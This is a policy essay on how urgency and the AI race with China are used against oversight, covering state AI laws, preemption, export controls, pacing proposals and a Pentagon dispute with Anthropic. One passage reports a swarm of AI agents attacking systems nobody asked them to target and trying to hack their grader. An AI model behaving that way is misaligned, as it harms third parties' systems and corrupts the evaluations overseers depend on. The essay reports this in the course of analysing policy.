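The people in charge could often have checked sooner than they thought. The Alsos mission needed a few days with the papers in Strasbourg, satellites nearly settled the missile gap within about a year, and Blix wanted a few more months to finish inspections in Iraq. Often the problem was that the people in charge had the evidence but did not believe it, as with the calcium from Bitterfeld, or that it no longer mattered to them.

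The most important finding for oversight is that a threat can be real without anyone having to drop oversight to meet it. Germany was a mortal danger to Britain, yet Parliament went on debating the air program. The steel strike did cause shortages, but Truman could still have asked for the court order that Congress had provided for. The Soviet Union did build a hydrogen bomb, but by York's estimate the United States could have spent months or even years considering its reply. In each case, anyone who cited the real threat as proof that there was no time for argument would have been wrong.

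It is also a mistake to assume that a government was wrong to act quickly because the threat turned out to be false. Roosevelt was right to start work on the atomic bomb, even though Germany was not close to building one. Nor does a premature deadline prove that the danger was imaginary. People who laughed at Churchill's figures in 1935 later learned that the danger from Germany was real.

Of these ten cases, the Manhattan Project comes closest to a success without oversight. The army built a new industry in about three years with almost no questions from Congress, and it is hard to believe that open hearings would have sped up the work or kept it secret from Germany. The race with Germany turned out to be imaginary, but the project might have gone the same way if the race had been real. Even so, the officials in charge did involve some legislators. By early 1944 they needed more money than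 they could hide in the budget, so they told a few House leaders what it was for, and later did the same in the Senate. The leaders agreed, and the work continued without a pause.

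## How is the argument used against AI laws?

In 2017 Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, met American intelligence officials and asked for billions of dollars in government money. He said his company needed it to keep up with China, which by his account had already begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most mental work as well as people can.) One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The New Yorker reported the episode, and Transformer's investigation of industry lobbying, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, retells it.

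The official may have misjudged Altman, and China had given Americans some reason to worry. Its government published a plan that year to become a world leader in AI by 2030. But a public industrial plan is very different from a secret crash program. Such a program would require China to pool the country's computing power, and Transformer points out that the government has made no concerted effort to do so.

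Altman and the defense contractors who made similar appeals wanted money. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. In January 2025 he took out a full-page newspaper ad telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Other companies found that the same appeal also worked against regulation. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

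The article's author disclosed that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds the Tarbell Center, where the author is a resident journalist. The foundation has funded research institutes that helped shape American limits on chip sales to China, and it has close links with Anthropic, which supports those limits. The foundation therefore has a stake in the disputes the article describes, though the author criticizes the race rhetoric of people it has funded.

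The table lists the main uses of the argument from 2018 to 2025.

| Date | Speaker and venue | Rule at stake | Kind of claim | Evidence of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, Senate hearing | Possible federal privacy rules | Cost | None |
| March 2021 | National Security Commission on AI, report to Congress | No particular rule | Time | Not relevant |
| Summer 2024 | Campaign website funded by Andreessen Horowitz, California | Safety tests under SB 1047 | Cost | Predictions |
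| February 2025 | JD Vance, Paris summit | European privacy and online-content laws | Cost | Small firms' legal bills, without figures |
| March 2025 | OpenAI, submission to the White House | State AI bills, copyright limits | Cost | A count of bills |
| May to July 2025 | Ted Cruz and House Republicans, Congress | Nearly all state AI laws | Cost | A count of bills |
| July 2025 | White House, AI Action Plan | State and federal rules | Cost | None |
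| December 2025 | President Trump, executive order | State AI laws | Cost | A count of state regimes |

Nearly all of these claims are that a rule would delay American developers, but none of the speakers estimated by how many weeks or months.

### Privacy rules and the commission on AI

Zuckerberg testified after news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Senators were considering privacy rules, and he warned them of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies. His full remark about facial recognition was milder than critics usually suggest. He accepted that companies should get special consent for such sensitive features, but wanted rules that still let American companies innovate. He was arguing about how strict the rules should be, and he gave the senators no figures to help them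 decide.

Congress set up the National Security Commission on AI in 2018, led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In its final report, the commission warned that the United States was not ready for competition in AI and that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It called for the armed forces to be ready to use AI by 2025, more research money, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

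The commission argued that the country had to act urgently, but it used that argument to ask for spending and did not ask Congress to give up oversight. It also recommended stronger protection for privacy and civil liberties when security agencies use AI. Its members had an obvious interest in government contracts, but they showed that people can believe there is an AI race without wanting to drop the rules.

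### The campaign against SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers before release, write safety plans, and be able to shut a model down. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged Californians to write to their representatives.

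Some of the opponents' reasoning was better than the slogan because it made a specific prediction about what companies would do, which could have turned out true or false. Developers feared being liable for what strangers did with models that anyone could download. If they stopped releasing such models, programmers might turn to Chinese ones.

Other parts of the case were weaker. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it was very unlikely to cover a start-up by accident. Developers could not have escaped it by moving to Texas, because it applied to companies doing business in California. A Chinese company selling models above that threshold in California would have faced the same duties, but one that stayed out of the state would not.

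California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were. The argument that regulation would help China may have added to the opposition, but Newsom didn't give it as his reason. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It took effect in January 2026, so researchers can now check whether it delays AI development.

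### From Paris to the AI Action Plan

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said the success of DeepSeek's R1 model proved Trump right, because Biden's order "hamstrung American AI companies". R1 was evidence that a Chinese company was competitive, but not that filing reports had slowed American companies down, since DeepSeek could have done just as well if they had filed none.

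At an international AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, Vice President Vance said that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" and criticized Europe's rules on privacy and online content. His best point was that European privacy law meant endless legal costs for small firms. He said large companies could afford those costs and sometimes asked for safety rules that would protect them from competitors. Vance also warned other countries against relying on authoritarian governments for technology, but his complaint about legal costs does not depend on competition with China.

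In March, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China and found that OpenAI invoked China in every policy proposal. The company wanted relief from state laws in return for working voluntarily with the federal government. It noted that state legislators had introduced 781 AI bills that year, but most bills never become law, and many concern matters such as faked videos or government purchasing that have little to do with how OpenAI builds its models.

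OpenAI had a better argument about copyright. It said the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked while American companies could not. It is at least clear how copyright limits could hurt American companies, because models learn from data. But Congress could give companies access to the data and still make them pay authors, so the argument doesn't show that training should be free.

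In May 2025 the House passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Federal action that blocks or overrides state laws is called preemption. Ted Cruz took up the proposal in the Senate. Supporters said companies could not beat China while obeying fifty sets of rules, but the bill offered no federal rules to replace them.

The Texas Tribune (2025) reported in late June that two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, had signed a letter against Cruz's provision. Most of the 47 Democrats also opposed it. On July 1 the Senate removed the provision by a vote of 99 to 1. Opponents from both parties objected that it would block laws protecting children and artists, which have little effect on who builds the best model.

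The ban's ten-year term was also hard to reconcile with the claim of urgency. If the race ended in three or four years, the ban would remain long after it had served its purpose. If the race lasted decades, the country would have time to study the state laws and block only the harmful ones.

Three weeks later the White House published the AI Action Plan, which told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend money. The plan also called for fewer federal rules, faster construction of data centers, and more government purchases of AI. But it supported some checks, including government tests of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, for national security risks.

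Senators held a hearing on the plan on September 10, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026). Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) reported that Cruz released a framework for "light-touch" regulation and a bill for a regulatory "sandbox" the same day. The bill would let companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules. Such waivers are easier to defend than a ban on state laws because officials would consider one rule and one company at a time.

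### The executive order and the fight in Congress

In November 2025 Trump said that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", and that China would easily catch up without one (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). He and his allies hoped to put preemption in the annual defense bill. Congress has to pass that bill every year, so attaching a measure to it leaves little time for debate, even if nobody claims there is an emergency. In a letter, Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, accused the industry of trying to "sneak a last-minute provision" through (Senator Markey's office, 2025).

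The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported a ten-year pause on state AI rules, calculated that the pause would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035, according to S&P Global (2025). That estimate covers the federal budget and doesn't measure how far state laws would set developers back against China.

House leaders gave up on using the defense bill to preempt state AI laws in early December. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, said the bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) called this the White House's second major defeat in Congress that year. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argued that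 both attempts failed because they would have blocked state rules without setting a meaningful federal standard.

On December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. He said the country was in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and complained that fifty sets of rules were especially hard on start-ups. He told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. His main example was a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. He said it might force models to give false answers, which is a serious charge but unrelated to delays in AI development.

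Alan Butler, who runs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The dispute resembles the one over Truman's steel seizure, since the president again cited national need after Congress had declined to act. But Truman took over the mills directly, while Trump mostly ordered lawsuits and restricted grants. Presidents can file lawsuits, and judges will decide them.

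Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, and in May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker one based on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but they were probably not the only reason, because Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024.

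In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would combine preemption with federal rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would block certain state laws for three years. In return, developers would have to publish safety information and report serious incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, complained in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

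In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office sets out three tiers of duties. Anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model would have to publish a report on its risks. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a safety framework and an annual audit. The very largest companies would have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess their safety continuously.

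The secretary of commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The secretary could renew a final order only after finding that the danger was still present, and would have to justify an order if the developer asked for a hearing. These limits are better than those Congress put on presidential emergencies in 1976, because an official would need new findings to extend the power.

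States could not impose new requirements for catastrophic-risk reports, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office lists no three-year limit on this ban, although Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still described one in September. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors, and enforce laws that apply to every business.

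Congress had not passed a preemption law by late November 2026. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. On November 19, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would keep state laws stricter than the federal one and override weaker ones. If Congress adopts it, companies will have a national minimum but could still face different rules in different states.

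### The case for one national rule

Defenders of preemption have a good argument that does not depend on competition with China. Complying with a law often involves a fixed cost, such as a lawyer's time or an annual report, and fixed costs fall hardest on small companies. As an invented example, suppose that twenty states each require a different annual report, and that each report costs $50,000. The total of $1 million a year is 0.01 percent of a large company's $10 billion AI budget, but a third of a start-up's $3 million budget.

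There is evidence that technology rules can drive out small companies. Rebecca Janssen and three other economists studied apps in Google's store and estimated in 2022 that Europe's privacy law had led about a third of them to leave, while the number of new apps fell by half. Some of those apps may have had little value, and people may value the privacy they gained, but a company that could not afford to comply would still have closed.

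The European law also replaced many national laws with a single rule, so the study is evidence about strict rules more than about a patchwork of different laws. A strict national AI law could hurt small firms as much as several mild state laws would. Defenders of preemption therefore need to explain what the national rule would require as well as who would write it.

The small-firm argument also applies to some laws more than others. Colorado's original act covered businesses that used AI to make decisions about hiring or lending, many of them fairly small. Laws on frontier models mostly cover companies that spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Start-ups may need relief from the first kind of law, but that is not evidence that safety tests for the largest developers will let China win. The best reply is that a start-up may grow into a leading developer, as OpenAI and Anthropic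 did. Lawmakers can allow for this by making the duties begin only once a company has grown.

A federal law might even save large developers time. In August 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats complained that federal treatment of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI was unpredictable, according to her office's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). LawAI, a legal research group, criticized the government for improvising a heavy-handed response in one case with powers not designed for frontier models. The affected company got no due process. If officials will intervene anyway when a model alarms them, clear rules would at least let developers plan for it.

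### China as a reason for more rules

People who want stricter rules for AI also appeal to the rivalry with China, most often when they argue for export controls on chips. These controls bind American companies, which lose sales because of them. The Biden administration introduced broad controls in October 2022. Officials who had worked on AI and national security at research institutes helped design them, including Jason Matheny, who had served on the National Security Commission on AI.

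Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for tighter controls because China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He wanted a trillion-dollar program to build data centers and power plants, and later started a fund that invests mostly in energy, chips and data centers.

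Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, calls the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks has argued that Chinese AI systems should run on American chips so that China has less reason to make its own. Amodei and Sacks both want the United States to beat China, but Amodei wants to keep the chips at home and Sacks wants to sell them. Both sides accept the danger from China, so it cannot settle their disagreement, which is about whether selling chips would strengthen China's AI companies more than it would weaken its chipmakers.

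Amodei has also supported some rules on companies like Anthropic. In June 2025 he opposed the ten-year moratorium as too blunt and called for a federal transparency standard. His position is consistent if he thinks that losing access to chips would slow China a lot and that publishing safety information would slow Anthropic very little. But export controls hurt Nvidia far more than Anthropic, and Anthropic's Chinese competitors need the chips, so his estimates need as much checking as Zuckerberg's.

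Democrats have combined rules on testing AI models with export controls. Chuck Schumer asked for a classified briefing on model testing, technology transfers to China and AI-enabled cyberattacks (*Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China*, 2026). Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for the leadership, wants mandatory independent evaluations and stronger export controls (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*, 2026). In their August letter, Gillibrand and her colleagues argued that erratic oversight could help Chinese models win wider acceptance (CyberScoop, *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks*). Obernolte, a Republican, promised that the FRONTIER Act would keep the United States "the global leader in AI" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national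 rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

Other supporters of oversight make urgency claims without mentioning China. In a letter released by his office in November 2026, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, warned of consequences "both profound and irreversible" and wrote, "Every day the Senate fails to act moves us closer to these potential dangers" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He gave no deadline and no estimate of how much danger a day's delay would add, so his claim is as hard to check as Johnson's claim that the United States would lose its edge. But unlike most people who claim urgency, he wanted more deliberation, asking for an open discussion among Democrats and suggesting a new committee on AI.

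Critics also question the loyalty of people who propose AI rules, usually when the proposal involves cooperating with China. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scientists and called for international rules on AI. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Doug Kelly, the head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded group, said that China was running a propaganda campaign against American data centers and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". Such a campaign may well exist, but Sanders could still be right that the two countries need common rules.

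### The argument in China

Chinese officials and companies use a similar argument at home, with the United States as the rival. A common saying in Chinese policy debates is that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. In April 2023 the internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI (systems that produce text or images) that would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. Chinese companies and lawyers objected that nobody could do this and that strict rules would hold back an industry that was already behind. The final version, published in July, required companies only to take effective steps to improve the data, exempted systems that they did not offer to the public, and gave development and security equal weight.

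The Chinese government also planned a general AI law in 2023 and 2024 but left it off its 2025 list of planned legislation without explaining why. Some Chinese scholars had argued that a general law would be premature, and fear of falling behind the United States may have contributed to the decision.

China never gave up binding rules, however. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must pass a security assessment and register the system with the government. These checks mostly concern political content, so they may do little to prevent accidents, but they do take companies time. American politicians who say China lets its developers do as they please leave this out.

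Lobbying is harder to trace in China, where companies rarely campaign against the government in public. Nobody there could run a website like the one against SB 1047. Companies can still complain in private or comment on draft rules, but outsiders see only how the rules change.

Chinese opponents of regulation can also quote American rhetoric. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released the AI Action Plan, which opens with a line about a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one session said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one remark at one meeting, but the effect is plausible. An official in Beijing who wants fewer rules can cite the American position, and officials in Washington can then cite looser Chinese rules as a reason to loosen their own.

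## How is it used against slowing AI and limiting its military use?

State AI laws might slow developers, but only as a side effect. In September 2026 the head of a leading AI company proposed deliberately slowing AI development, and opponents again pointed to China. By then, the Pentagon had spent much of the year fighting the same company over limits on military use of its models.

### Amodei's essay

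In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Anthropic head Dario Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI models more capable. In January he had thought this practically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed down, as Puel (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. By June his company wanted the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI said that same week that no single company should decide the pace.

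Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

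Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee, as some bank supervisors do. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei did not want to halt training. He thought even an extra year or two, spent on making models safer, could greatly reduce the danger.

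On China, Amodei sounded much like the people who would soon attack him. In a passage that Bauschard (2026) quotes in *The Race to What?*, he agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He wrote that Chinese projects would take the risks American companies were avoiding, and that if they got away with it, China could dominate democracies militarily. He therefore thought American companies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead.

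Amodei also wanted to increase the American lead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or the machines for making them, and to crack down on smuggling. He expected such measures to widen the lead significantly over three to five years, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

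Amodei was treating the lead as a budget. Suppose that American developers are L months ahead and slow down to a fraction s of China's speed. They lose 1 − s months of their lead every month, so the lead lasts

L ÷ (1 − s) months.

A country that led China by eight months would lose its lead after eight months of a complete halt, or after sixteen months of working at half speed. The eight-month figure is invented, and a real estimate could be badly wrong. If officials believed the lead was eight months when it was three, a slowdown that looked safe would put China ahead.

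The budget might also last longer. Bessent told Congress on September 15 that Chinese companies "distill" American models, meaning they train their own models on the American models' answers (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). If Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation, slower American progress would leave less to copy and slow China down too.

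Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues. But he complains that Amodei never says what the lead is in, or how a better model would produce military domination, which also requires factories, minerals and trained people. He also sees a contradiction in Amodei fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI will obey Beijing. That criticism is only partly fair, because Amodei named loss of control as the first danger of a Chinese lead and domination as the second. Bauschard warns, more convincingly, that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or try to sabotage American AI if they thought American companies were close to a lasting advantage.

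### The replies in Washington

Bessent spoke before the essay came out. ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes him saying that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, and that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter". His wording closely matches the logic that securitization scholars describe, in which one threat makes every other question irrelevant. But he was talking about winning a race, and did not say that this ruled out safety rules.

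President Trump responded the day after the essay appeared, saying he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He acknowledged that some regulation was needed but named no rules, and he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". On September 14 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that China would gain most from a slowdown (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’*). He also complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers.

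The claims about a conspiracy and negative forces are about loyalty, and even if true, they would not show that Amodei's forecast was wrong. Trump's better argument was that winning would itself help deal with the risks. A country well ahead of its rivals has time to be careful and more power to set terms for everyone else. But this works only if the leading country slows down at some point, and Trump didn't say when that would be.

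House Speaker Mike Johnson, who refused a moratorium that week, also rejected the idea of a transnational agency to regulate AI. In Britain, Leavy (2026) agreed with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei had proposed slowing down only as far as the lead over China allowed, so whether the plan would help China depends on the size of that lead and on whether chip controls work.

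David Sacks, by then co-chairman of a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the companies to slow themselves down. In a post that Superville and Tang quote, he wrote that if they didn't want superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything), they could simply agree among themselves not to build it. It was a good reply to executives who call for restraint while leading AI development themselves. But Amodei had written that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. Competitors who agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law.

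Trump brought the heads of AI companies to the White House on September 29. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up his terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that he and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The administration had rejected a slowdown but accepted some checks, as long as the companies ran them.

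### The reaction in China

Chinese critics objected mainly to the export controls. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI". The state-run newspaper Global Times interviewed several researchers. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology commentator, called the proposal groundless and hostile. He pointed out that Amodei admitted he would eventually need China's cooperation, yet wanted to cut off its supply of chips. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

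Amodei could answer that the controls make an American slowdown feasible and give China a reason to bargain. To Beijing, the same controls look like an attempt to keep China behind for good. Xiao is right about Anthropic's commercial interest, and that interest is a good reason to check Amodei's estimates.

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, expected AI to match his programming within six months to a year. He wrote in September that if he held back, other companies would carry on and end his career anyway, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that his post went viral in China. He also said that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, much as many Americans do not want Chinese companies to control it.

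### What Trump and Xi agreed

On September 16, Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China in talks that weekend, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*. President Xi Jinping visited Washington from September 23 to 25. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results. The seventh is an agreement to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November.

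Trump and Xi also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, according to a White House statement reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xi said AI must develop under human control, but the summit was "short on breakthroughs", according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). The announced results included no promise by either country to slow AI development or let the other inspect its laboratories.

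A communication channel with China could still be valuable. If a swarm of American AI agents attacked a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might take it for an act of war unless somebody in Washington called to explain. In early October, Bessent said that the United States would propose an emergency notification system, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026). *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that he still criticized "alarmism" about AI but granted that more cooperation with China was desirable.

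Less than four weeks earlier, Bessent had said that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. The two statements are compatible, just as the United States and the Soviet Union could set up a hotline in 1963 and keep building missiles.

### One-sided and mutual pauses

A development pause, meaning a halt or slowdown in building more capable AI, can apply to one country or several. Most objections that cite China assume the pause would apply only to the United States.

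| Objection | One-sided American pause | Mutual, verified pause |
|---|---|---|
| China would keep going and take the lead | Applies | Does not apply while the pause holds |
| China would cheat | Does not apply, since China has promised nothing | Applies if inspectors could miss a large project |
| China would refuse to stay in second place | Does not apply | Applies to getting an agreement |
| Verification would need an intrusive international agency | Does not apply | May apply |
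| New medicines and other benefits would come later | Applies | Applies |

The first objection, which Trump and Johnson made, is that China would win if America stopped alone. This doesn't apply to what Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who resigned over his fears about AI, was asking for, because he wanted both countries to slow down. In Superville and Tang's report, he hopes that Chinese developers will come to the same conclusion and agree to "mutual slowing".

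Coxon was too optimistic in thinking that such cooperation "should be easy". Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to use threats to get China to accept a mutual deal. This is a problem for Amodei's plan. A wider American lead makes a one-sided slowdown safer, but it could make a mutual one harder to negotiate, because China would give up more by agreeing to freeze the lead.

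Verification is difficult too. In 1949 Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi could expect fallout to reveal a hydrogen bomb test. Training a model produces no fallout, although the largest data centers are visible from space and use as much power as a city. Amodei's embedded evaluators could check what happens inside a company, but Beijing would have to agree to let them in, and Washington would have to agree to accept Chinese or neutral ones. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests making companies use all of their computing power to run existing models instead of improving them, a rule that would be relatively simple to enforce within one country.

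The clearest example of a one-sided proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. An American law cannot stop Chinese laboratories, so the objection about China applies in full unless China agrees to similar limits. Sanders has also called for international rules. A country that had already limited its own AI development might be more convincing when it asked others to do the same, but it would have less to offer them in return.

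The magazine Reason argued that the bill's definitions would make today's AI illegal, an objection that does not depend on competition with China. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the leaders of OpenAI, made a more flexible proposal on November 30. The Next Web reported that they wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would rise over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

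They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied with Anthropic's figures and an offer to work together, but warned that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Gaming would be an even bigger problem between countries, since each would suspect the other of reporting whatever score kept it under the limit. And if only American companies signed up, the agreement would be a one-sided slowdown, limited in the same way as Amodei's.

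Amodei does not want a full stop, even a mutual one. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. A verified agreement would address only the first reason. He does want a law requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, as well as speed limits to keep AI from improving itself without human control.

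### Hegseth's instruction

Military officials have gone further than Trump or Johnson and said outright that being slow is worse than being careless. In a January 9, 2026 memo setting out an AI strategy for the armed forces, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He told officials to weigh risks as if the country were already at war.

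In the memo, Hegseth called for the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, along with slow contracting and hiring, and set up a board that could waive any requirement not written into a statute. He also gave procurement officials 180 days to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, so that suppliers could not impose their own limits.

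In May 2025, he had already cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office, which Congress created in 1983, by roughly half. The January memo did not itself repeal Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. The directive requires senior officials to review such weapons and requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But it is not a law, so a defense secretary can change it without Congress's approval.

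Hegseth's complaint was reasonable, because if certifying software takes a year and new models come out every few weeks, soldiers will always be using an obsolete one. Imperfect alignment also matters little in a program that drafts supply orders. But his rule covers drones too, and the two risks he compares, delay and imperfect alignment, are very different for them. The memo contained no estimate of how long testing had been taking or how often it had caught something dangerous.

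### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and its model Claude was the first frontier model on the military's classified networks. The company barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person involved. The "any lawful use" policy ruled out both limits.

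On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to drop Anthropic's limits on military use of its AI. The Pentagon threatened that if he refused, it would either cancel the contract and declare Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make the company cooperate. Congress passed that act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could make companies put defense orders first.

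Amodei refused, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He too believed that survival was at stake, and his statement opened by affirming the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. But he argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that using it in them would endanger American soldiers and civilians. On surveillance, he argued that the law did not yet account for AI's ability to assemble a detailed picture of anyone's life from data that the government may legally buy. He also pointed out that the two threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

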